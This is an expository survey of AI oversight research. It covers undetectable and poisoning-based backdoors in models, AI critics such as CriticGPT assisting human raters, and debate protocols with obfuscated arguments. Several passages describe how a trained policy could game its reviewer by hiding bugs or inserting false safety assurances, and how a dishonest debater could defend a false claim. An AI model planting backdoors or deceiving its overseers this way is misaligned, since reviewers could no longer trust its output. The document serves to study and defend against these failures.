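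"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications that the company hasn't seen, and the model does well. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests measure accuracy on ordinary applications, and altered ones are so rare that random testing has essentially no chance of including one.

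The theorem comes in two versions, depending on what the bank can see:

- If the bank can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the company can backdoor any model. No efficient method will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge without the key.
- If the bank can also see all the model's weights and the training data, the result covers only certain simple networks built on random features. For these, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The assumption here is that particular problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, or for another type of network, that it is hard to find a certain pattern hidden in random data.

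Here "efficient" means polynomial-time, the same standard as for P. The theorem's assumptions rule out only polynomial-time methods, so the sub-exponential method for 3-SAT doesn't refute them by itself. The theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable, or that a backdoor like this could arise without somebody planting it.

The version in which the bank sees everything is more striking, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. A detector can use that distribution as a reference for what a clean model should look like, but pre-trained models have no comparable reference. Later work extended the idea to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a still-impractical technique for scrambling programs.

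Another gap was that outsiders might be able to cause the same trouble without the key, which would make a backdoor of little use. Slightly altered inputs that fool a model are common even without a backdoor, and in one of the 2022 constructions an outsider can do better than the holder of the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) closed this gap for a class of deep networks. Its backdoor is a secret change that the trainer can add to any input while leaving the model's output almost the same. In one demonstration, the model's internal representation of a picture of a boot was much closer to that of a visibly altered copy than to that of another boot.

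If the first layer of the network compresses n numbers into m, the strength of this backdoor grows roughly as 2^(n/m). A test can beat guessing at telling backdoored models from honest ones by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as √(m/n), however much computing power it uses. A checker with unlimited computing power could find the secret change by trying everything. But finding one wouldn't prove that anybody had planted it, because honest models in this class also contain such changes, although nobody already knows where to look for them.

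The class excludes many networks. A network in it must have a random first layer that stays fixed during training, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Companies don't usually train large language models with a fixed random first layer.

How a flaw gets into a model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install through training. The defender therefore needs no more labelled examples to find the backdoor than the attacker needed to plant it.

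Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem. The result is reassuring about one route for an attack, but the defender needs examples labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, and a clever attacker would make those scarce. Kaneko treats collecting them as a separate problem, though it may be most of the difficulty in practice.

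### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe methods that remove a backdoor without first detecting it. They compare this to washing germs off your hands without seeing them, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, say 1,000. Suppose it is usually right but gives a wrong answer to 300 + 450. Instead of asking for that sum, you pick a random number, such as 617, and ask for three others:

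1. 300 + 617, which gives 917.
2. 450 − 617, which gives 833, because −167 and 833 differ by 1,000.
3. 917 + 833, which gives 750, the right answer.

You never asked the program the question it fails on. If it errs on a random 15% of questions, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. If you repeat this with 101 different random numbers and take the most common result, you will be right at least about 99% of the time, but you still won't know whether the program had a backdoor or where it was.

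In this example the errors fall at random. An attacker could instead make the program fail on every question that begins with 300, so the first step would always go wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues develop methods for machine-learning models that deal with this by making each query, taken alone, look like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can't be wrong on many of these queries.

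The method assumes that the task has a suitable structure. For example, you can rewrite a sum as other sums because addition has a simple structure. The proofs cover tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a small decision tree. The method also has to use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise you could just train one. Nobody knows how to break the question "is this safety argument sound?" into random-looking questions whose answers can be recombined, and it may not be possible.

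Other defences change how the model is made. In the 2022 construction that withstands a full inspection, the company has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. The bank can prevent this by supplying those numbers and requiring the company to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. This works when the bank is buying only computing power, but is much harder to apply when the bank also wants the company's judgment about how to train the model, as people would if they asked an AI system to do research. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a trigger, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that still works. Further training by the bank doesn't reliably help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some of their backdoors survive it.

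A checker could also test only whether a given input is a trigger, without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker picks a function that answers yes or no. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker changes the function's answer on that trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

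One strategy is to redo a small part of the work. The defender takes m random examples labelled by the suspect function, uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the function's answer. It repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. m must be large enough for a good prediction but small enough that the examples probably include none of the changed answers. Let d be the largest number of inputs on which functions of this kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. The prediction is then wrong at most a fraction d/m of the time, and the chance of drawing a changed answer is at most about mε. If d is 100, ε is one in a million and m is 10,000, both are at most 1%. The defender can win reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d, if computing time is no obstacle.

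When computing time is limited, whether a defence exists depends on the kind of function. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes only as long as running the tree once. Learning the tree from examples takes longer, so in this case checking is faster than redoing the work, even against an attacker. For functions computed by arbitrary circuits of reasonably small size, they proved that no efficient defence exists, under assumptions that include secure obfuscation. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence of this kind can cover every network. One might still cover the networks that ordinary training produces, but nobody has proved this.

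## Critiques written by AI models as help for raters

An AI critic searches for flaws, so the rater only has to confirm what it reports. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". The program works out the full path of the requested file and tests whether it begins with "/safedir". The test looks right, but it also accepts files in a folder called "/safedir-old", because their paths begin the same way. The critic writes that users could exploit the test by giving a folder a similar name. A rater who would never have thought of this can confirm it in a minute by trying a path such as "/safedir-old/passwords.txt".

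The same critique also listed the program's opening of files only for reading as a possible security problem. It is a minor one at most, but the rater has to work that out too. So a critic protects the rater only if it finds and reports the flaw, and the rater can tell real flaws from invented ones.

A critic helps a rater catch a hidden flaw only if the critic finds the flaw and reports it, and the rater believes the report, so the success rates of these steps multiply. If a critic finds 80% of hidden flaws and reports 90% of those it finds, and the rater believes 90% of the true reports, then the rater learns of about 65% of the hidden flaws through the critic (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

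Researchers measure a critic's *recall*, the share of real flaws that it reports, and its *precision*, the share of its reports that identify real flaws. High recall is easy to get on its own, because a critic that objects to every line of a program will include the line with the flaw. But the rater would then have to search every line for the flaw, which the critic was supposed to do.

### The first experiments, on summaries

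Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries that answered questions about a passage, such as what a story's setting was. One answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. A single model learned, by imitating people, to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write critiques, so the critic had the same abilities as the summariser.

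The researchers then asked raters to find as many faults as they could in summaries of longer passages. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people who deliberately included a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice. Raters worked either alone or with eight critiques from the model.

Raters who were given model-written critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They found something to criticise in the model's own summaries 78% of the time, compared with 54% without the critiques. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, up from 27%.

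Raters with help could also have reported more faults simply because they believed bad critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge the faults that raters reported. The writers considered 71% of the faults valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't, so raters with help weren't noticeably less accurate. They also found more valid faults per summary, 0.96 compared with 0.62 without help.

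The AI critiques helped raters most with minor faults and omissions, and raters still missed more than half of the flaws that someone had hidden on purpose. The task was also easy, taking people about ten minutes at most. The people who wrote the misleading summaries were trying to fool a reader and hadn't tried their flaws on the critic first.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Raters found no fault in fewer than 15% of the worst models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models', though they may have missed some faults. Even so, the larger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often. This is encouraging because it means the models' ability to critique improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise.

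But Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold if they used reinforcement learning to train both summarization and critiquing. They had trained their policy only to imitate people and had not rewarded it for writing summaries that pass a check, so the trend is weak evidence about a policy that has been rewarded that way.

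They also compared this set-up with the theory of P and NP. Someone who can recognise a valid critique could, in principle, settle questions of the form

there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, C is not a valid criticism of A.

In theory, critics look very powerful if they produce a valid critique whenever one exists. The rater can then judge critiques instead of the answer itself, and computer scientists think the questions that can be settled this way go beyond NP.

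### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

A person can usually tell a photo of a cat from a photo of a dog but may struggle to say how. A model can similarly recognise that an answer is bad without producing a critique that shows why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and then choosing between them in two ways:

- By detection: the model gives a probability that each answer has a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower probability.
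- By critique: the model criticises each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious fault.

If selecting answers by detection gives better results than selecting them by critique, the model can detect more flaws than it puts into words. The *detection-critique gap* is the difference in quality between the answers selected by the two methods.

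The gap was positive on summaries and stayed about the same for models of different sizes. It was also positive on 3-SAT puzzles, but negative on addition and reading-comprehension questions. A person checks the critiques, which gives the critique method some extra help on easy tasks. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate", and called reducing the gap an important priority.

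Saunders and colleagues also gave their largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and tested two ways of using the model to pick the honest one. One used its direct judgment, and the other used its best critique of each summary, chosen by the model's own helpfulness scores. Generating more critiques improved the second method, but it never did as well as direct judgment.

A rater can confirm only the flaws that the critic describes, so training a model on the rater's approval can favour outputs with flaws that the model can detect but can't explain. On summaries, larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them didn't shrink. This gives developers little reason to hope that better models will close it.

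Rewarding the policy according to the model's direct judgment, without an explanation, works if that judgment is reliable, but the model learns it from human labels. If nobody has noticed a common type of security hole, people will label code containing it as safe, and the model will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole, and a person who read the description could confirm it. Saunders and colleagues make this argument for critics, and it is a good one because it applies where raters' usual checks fail.

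The gap is also hard to interpret. A detector might guess that a summary is flawed because it recognises a careless contractor's writing style, without having found a flaw. Detectors can also miss flaws that critics find. McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where their largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A detector's verdict is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic can find, and they left measuring the gap for future work.

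### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

Summaries are a poor test of a critic, because people disagree about what counts as a fault. Code is better in this respect. McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code, mostly using bugs that contractors had planted:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug. In one example, a function should return several separate empty lists, and the altered version returns the same list several times. Anything you add to one list then appears in all of them.
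2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches it every time, the contractor is supposed to make the bug trickier, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
4. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, already knowing which bug a good critique should mention.
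5. CriticGPT trains on these rankings by RLHF.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. Critic models trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

For comparison, contractors reviewed code without help, spending about 50 minutes per item, and they could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. On code with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, though some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

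But the models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Training reduced this, and it was still common. In general, a critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each item and choosing the one with the highest value of

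reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ gives longer critiques, with higher recall and lower precision. They didn't know which value would be best for training a policy.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often kept them unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. A second contractor preferred the resulting reviews to those of unassisted people about 60% of the time. The combined reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone, but they contained fewer invented bugs. So people helped mainly by filtering CriticGPT's comments. That is their intended role, but it also means that they usually didn't catch the flaws CriticGPT missed.

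CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, and most of this data wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem in one of these answers, a second reviewer who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second reviewer did this for 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a reviewer may believe a critique that is wrong.

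### Whether raters can recognise an invented flaw

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes mislabel code after seeing a bug that CriticGPT invented. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a case where AI help had a similar effect on a preference question.

In one example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), raters had to guess which of two answers a user had preferred. Three raters without help all guessed correctly, though none was very confident. Three others saw an AI model's argument that the closing questions about a movie in the preferred answer seemed out of place, and all three chose the other answer. The researchers selected this single item as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

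*EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment from a rather different field, judging teaching videos. Researchers planted errors in an AI system's judgments and asked experts whether they agreed with the judgments. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgments.

Suppose raters treated a critic's comments the same way, and half of the comments were real. Out of 100 comments, they would accept 45 of the 50 real ones and 28 of the 50 invented ones. About 62% of the accepted comments would be real, a small improvement over the original 50%.

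Raters of code can probably do better, because they can often run the program. If a critic supplies a failing input, such as the year 1900 for the leap-year program, the rater can easily check whether the flaw is real. A vague critique such as "This could be insecure in some configurations" is much harder to confirm or dismiss. A developer could require a failing input with every critique. The critic could then no longer report possible flaws that it can't demonstrate, so precision would rise but recall would fall.

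### How closely planted bugs resemble an optimized policy's flaws

The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT were trying to defeat a critic, which makes their bugs a better test than ordinary mistakes. But a bug only had to escape the critic at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of this is 1 − q³, so a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time would still qualify about 49% of the time. Training puts far more pressure on a policy to defeat the critic, because it rewards the policy over many attempts.

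McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. They note that the natural bugs were easy to catch because the set included only bugs that a person had already caught. So neither set contained natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which are the ones ordinary training would favour.

Before the researchers added the search over candidate critiques, training on planted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A policy trained against this critic could easily pass by making errors of those types. Developers could respond by planting a wider range of bugs, but they would have to think of the types first.

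Planted errors can also be too easy to recognise. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI peer reviewers on research papers into which a language model had inserted contradictions. Human raters looked at 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% disrupted the flow between sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The AI reviewers still did relatively poorly. If a system does poorly on errors that stand out a little, it will probably do worse on errors that training has shaped to blend in.

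CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code whose bugs could each be pointed out in one place. OpenAI says real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer and that it had not yet tackled these. An optimized policy might well produce such flaws, since each part would look acceptable to a critic that examined it alone.

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people tell correct programs from incorrect ones. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times, then collected pairs of programs in which one passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct, without running either. Critiques gave them no significant help. The researchers suspected that this was because ChatGPT got many attempts at each problem, and so used far more computing power than the critic model, which wrote only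 one critique of each program.

This is closer to the case of an optimized policy than the main experiment is, because people were judging programs produced by a long search. But nobody had rewarded the policy for fooling the contractors, and the researchers didn't test whether the critic would have succeeded with more computing power. Still, the result suggests that whether a critic helps depends on how much computing power it and the policy get.

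### Automated code review at OpenAI

Trębacz's December 2025 account of code review at OpenAI covers this question of computing power with much stronger models. The reviewer it describes can read the whole codebase and run programs, whereas many earlier systems were given little more than the changed lines. This access helped GPT-5 catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

OpenAI wants the reviewer to make comments with a high value of

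P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes an engineer 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the bug would take 300 minutes to deal with later, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 9% chance of being correct. If the bug would take only 15 minutes, the comment needs at least an 86% chance.

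By this formula, a critic should report even a faint suspicion of a disastrous flaw. But if each report had only a 9% chance of being correct, engineers would read about ten false alarms for every real bug, and they might stop reading. Trębacz says people bypass a noisy reviewer, so OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision. This is sensible for a product that engineers can choose not to use, but it is a problem when flaws are well hidden, because the critic may have only a faint suspicion, and a cautious critic won't report it. Trębacz recommends a different setting for training, where automated checks should catch as many potential mistakes as possible and false alarms matter less.

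To compare the effort of checking code with the effort of writing it, OpenAI collected bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much computing power the new reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing power used by the model that wrote the code. More computing power mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. Trębacz's explanation is that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen checks.

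This is some of the best evidence that checking can take little effort in real software work. But as Trębacz notes, the test contained only bugs that people had already identified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a codebase has 100 serious bugs and people know about 60 of them. A reviewer that finds 54 of the known bugs and none of the others would score 90% on this test, despite finding only 54% of all the bugs. The test can't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that everyone has missed. It is also somewhat easy because an AI reviewer had already found each of these bugs.

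Even on known bugs, the reviewer did worse on code written by the model than on code written by people, and its recall on the model's code also fell faster as its computing power was cut. Model-written bugs may be harder to find, or the reviewer may share the policy's blind spots, since the same model does both jobs, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI also looks for signs that the model has learned to avoid its own checks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes the coding model writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Trębacz considers the reviewer similarly effective on both and takes this as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much, while conceding that there is no clean direct measurement. The sign is weak because if the model got better at hiding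 serious bugs, the reviewer would stop commenting on them, and its remaining comments could be as useful as before.

### Critics that believe assurances

Trębacz also worries that engineers will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. AI reviewers can make a similar mistake when told that code is safe.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models real functions with known security holes, along with the repaired versions, and asked whether each was vulnerable. They also gave the models notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others falsely said that a missing safety check was present, or that the repaired version lacked a check. One false note said that line 12 tested whether a number was negative, when that line only returned an error code.

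The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations and 64% when given false assurances. For four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later, the detection rate fell by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any model. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check that was reported missing and found it.

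The models' written answers suggest why. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. A warning led it to examine the code, but an assurance often led it to move on. qwen-plus, however, disputed assurances at least as often as alarms.

Disproving a false assurance might also just be harder than disproving a false alarm, because you have to establish that a check is absent rather than point to one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this on only one model, deepseek-chat, by asking it to verify each claim separately. It now refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually disprove false assurances but had not been checking them. It also wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings, so a developer who adds this step risks discarding real flaws.

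Telling a model to treat assurances as unverified claims didn't work reliably. It seemed very effective on the first set of functions, but the improvement on new ones was much smaller and could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. With the same method, qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could also have been chance.

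Code usually contains assurances, such as a comment that an earlier line has already checked the input. If such comments make a critic less likely to check for itself, training a policy to pass the critic's review could teach the policy to write them, whether or not they are true. This remains a prediction, because Liu and Gao wrote their false notes themselves and didn't train a policy. A developer could have the critic verify every assurance separately, which would take about twice as many calls to the model.

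Even then, some false assurances would get through. Liu and Gao compared 57 pairs of functions that had both kinds of false note. When deepseek-chat checked the claims one by one, it refuted every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions but failed to refute at least one for each of the other 21. A policy hiding a single flaw may need only one false assurance to get past the critic. These assurances were also fairly easy to check, because the critic could disprove each one by reading the function it was given, whereas many real assurances depend on code elsewhere.

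## Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

A policy can dispute what a critic reports, and the rater then has to decide which model to believe. *Debate* is a method for settling such disputes. One model, the *prover*, gives and defends an answer, and a critic attacks whichever step looks weakest. They argue about smaller and smaller parts of the question until a person, the *judge*, can decide the part that remains, and training rewards the winner.

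*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The prover traces the function step by step to defend the value. The critic then picks one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use doesn't match it. The judge can look up the version quickly without reading the rest of the code.

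### Why a lie should be easy to refute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Their hope rests on the fact that if a set of subclaims would together prove a false conclusion, at least one of them is false. The critic can pick a false subclaim, and the prover then has to defend it with further subclaims, at least one of which is also false.

Suppose every claim rests on ten others and the debate goes six rounds deep. The full argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the debate follows a single path, so the judge decides only one of them. If the argument is flawed and the critic picks a false claim in every round, the claim the judge decides is false and the critic wins. If the argument is correct throughout, the critic has no false claim to pick.

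Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of bits of the debate the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

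But the PSPACE result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the false subclaim. For real models, we have to hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a critic about as capable as the prover can find the flaw in a false argument.

### What went wrong when people debated physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of this hope in which people played every role. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. To qualify, judges recruited from an online platform had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

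Dishonest debaters used many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter most of them. For example, a debater could say something vague and later settle on whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy was to question a teammate about the statement when that teammate had seen the debate only up to that point. If the teammate's answer didn't match what the debater said later, the opponent could show the judge the contradiction.

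*Obfuscated arguments* are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate, though both may know that the conclusion is false. The researchers who named this problem had no remedy for it.

There is a recipe for making them. Suppose you have to defend a false claim F. Pick a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. Then make two claims:

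1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

A debater can make two claims, one that is wrong only if an unsettled statement A is false and another that is wrong only if A is true. Exactly one claim is wrong, but the opponent can't tell which. The debater can defend each claim the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Arguments about a physical subject such as icebergs don't split this neatly, but Barnes and Christiano thought the tactic could work on every physics question they had studied.

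### The RSA-2048 example

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 is composite, even though neither can factor it.

Suppose the prover nevertheless claims that it is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the prover only has to deny that there is one in that range. It picks a number X within the range, such that the factor seems equally likely to lie on either side, and makes two claims:

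1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

(Barnes and Christiano split the whole range of possible factors. Stopping at the square root leaves only one factor to look for.)

The critic knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If it could reliably tell, it could factor the number by splitting the remaining range about a thousand times.

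The critic also has a good argument of its own. A primality test reports that RSA-2048 is composite, and there is a proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never wrongly calls a number composite. But the prover can give the same reply that the critic gave, that one of these two steps is wrong and it doesn't know which. If the debate continues into either argument, the judge sees nearly the same thing:

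| | Honest argument for a true conclusion | Obfuscated argument for a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The side making the argument | claims that every step is very probably right | claims that every step is very probably right |
| The other side | claims that there is an error somewhere but can't locate it | claims that there is an error somewhere but can't locate it |
| One step, checked at random | is right | is almost always right |

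The judge could accept an argument until somebody shows an error in it, but then obfuscated arguments win. If the judge instead rejects any long argument that an opponent insists contains an error, dishonest opponents can defeat true arguments.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a real debate. The critic could probably convince the judge that checking a lemma is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the lemma had an error, the prover should be able to find it, whereas nobody should expect the critic to find the factor.

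The honest and dishonest physics arguments did not differ so obviously. Honest ones were also long, and an error in any of many steps could undermine them. One already had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. The largest disagreement at the ends of its branches was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to ask.

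An honest debater may also know that an argument is suspicious without being able to convince the judge. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems can often sense that an approach will hide mistakes, but that feeling comes from experience and doesn't break down into steps that a layperson can check.

### Which arguments survive

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only when a search through random parts of it would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. For that to hold, the argument must be either small enough for the available computing power to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. In the second case, a modest sample of a wrong argument would probably include a flaw.

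When debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can verify only answers to problems in a class called MA, which is a large step down from PSPACE. For these problems, somebody can write out a complete proof that a checker using random numbers can verify quickly. The proof can still be far too long for a person to read. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to be checked this way. Experts can reasonably be 90% confident about many things without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

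Obfuscated arguments are probably the strongest reason not to rely on critics. The critics that Saunders and colleagues studied could often identify a bad summary without explaining why it was bad, and better training might improve their explanations. In the RSA example, the critic is honest, as capable as the prover and able to determine that the conclusion is false, but it has no flaw to show the judge. Making both models more capable doesn't obviously help, because a more capable prover can choose statements that are harder to settle.

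The evidence that this happens outside cryptography is weaker. People built the physics arguments on purpose, and according to the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, nobody had systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters already had plenty of easier tricks.

### Writing out the whole argument

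One solution is to give up on following a single path. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *doubly-efficient debate*, which works in three steps:

1. The prover writes out its entire computation. Wherever a step calls for human judgment, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The critic points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge decides whether that step is right.

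Each step is small enough for either model to check, so the critic can find an error by checking them all. In this setting, refuting a lie is provably easier than lying. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the original computation took, even against an opponent that uses far more.

The number of human judgments also doesn't grow with the length of the computation, though it can still be enormous. If people's answers vary, the prover has to state a probability for each one, and the critic can stop the debate where it thinks a probability is wrong. In the version that Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out, the judge then collects

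192 × d² × log 100

samples, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how strongly the final result can react to small changes in the probabilities. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, settling one dispute about a human judgment would take about 20 million answers. Constants in proofs are often much larger than practice requires, but even a thousandth of this would be a lot of work for a person.

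A more basic problem is that the prover has to write everything out. For the change to a program, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model may also have learned shortcuts that people can't check directly. If a shortcut takes a million steps and the checkable version takes the square of that, the prover has to write a trillion steps.

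The obvious remedy, letting the prover use its shortcuts and expand only the step that the critic disputes, brings obfuscated arguments back because the prover can rely on claims that neither model can settle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting the critic show that the prover doesn't know whether its claims are true. In the RSA example, the critic could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the prover which range contains a factor of the product. If the copy can't answer, the prover probably couldn't have known its original claims either.

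This works only when the critic can make a similar problem whose answer it secretly knows. For some hard puzzles, such as Bitcoin's proof-of-work puzzles, producing even one solved example is difficult. Nobody has turned the idea into a general method.

### Making the prover find the mistake

*Prover-estimator debate*, which first appeared in 2025, keeps the single path but changes what each side has to do. An *estimator* takes the critic's place. It doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. In the revised version from July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set it out roughly like this:

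1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer being yes.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The rules compare these with its earlier probability for the whole claim, and the prover wins points if it bet in the right direction.
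5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2. In the last round, human judgment decides the bet.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the range of possible factors into four parts, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that no part contains one. The estimator knows that exactly one of these four claims is false, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover can choose one and bet that 75% is too low. If the debate correctly settles that claim, the prover gains 0.25 points three times in four and loses 0.75 points one time in four, so it gains nothing on average. It also gains nothing on average by betting that 75% is too high.

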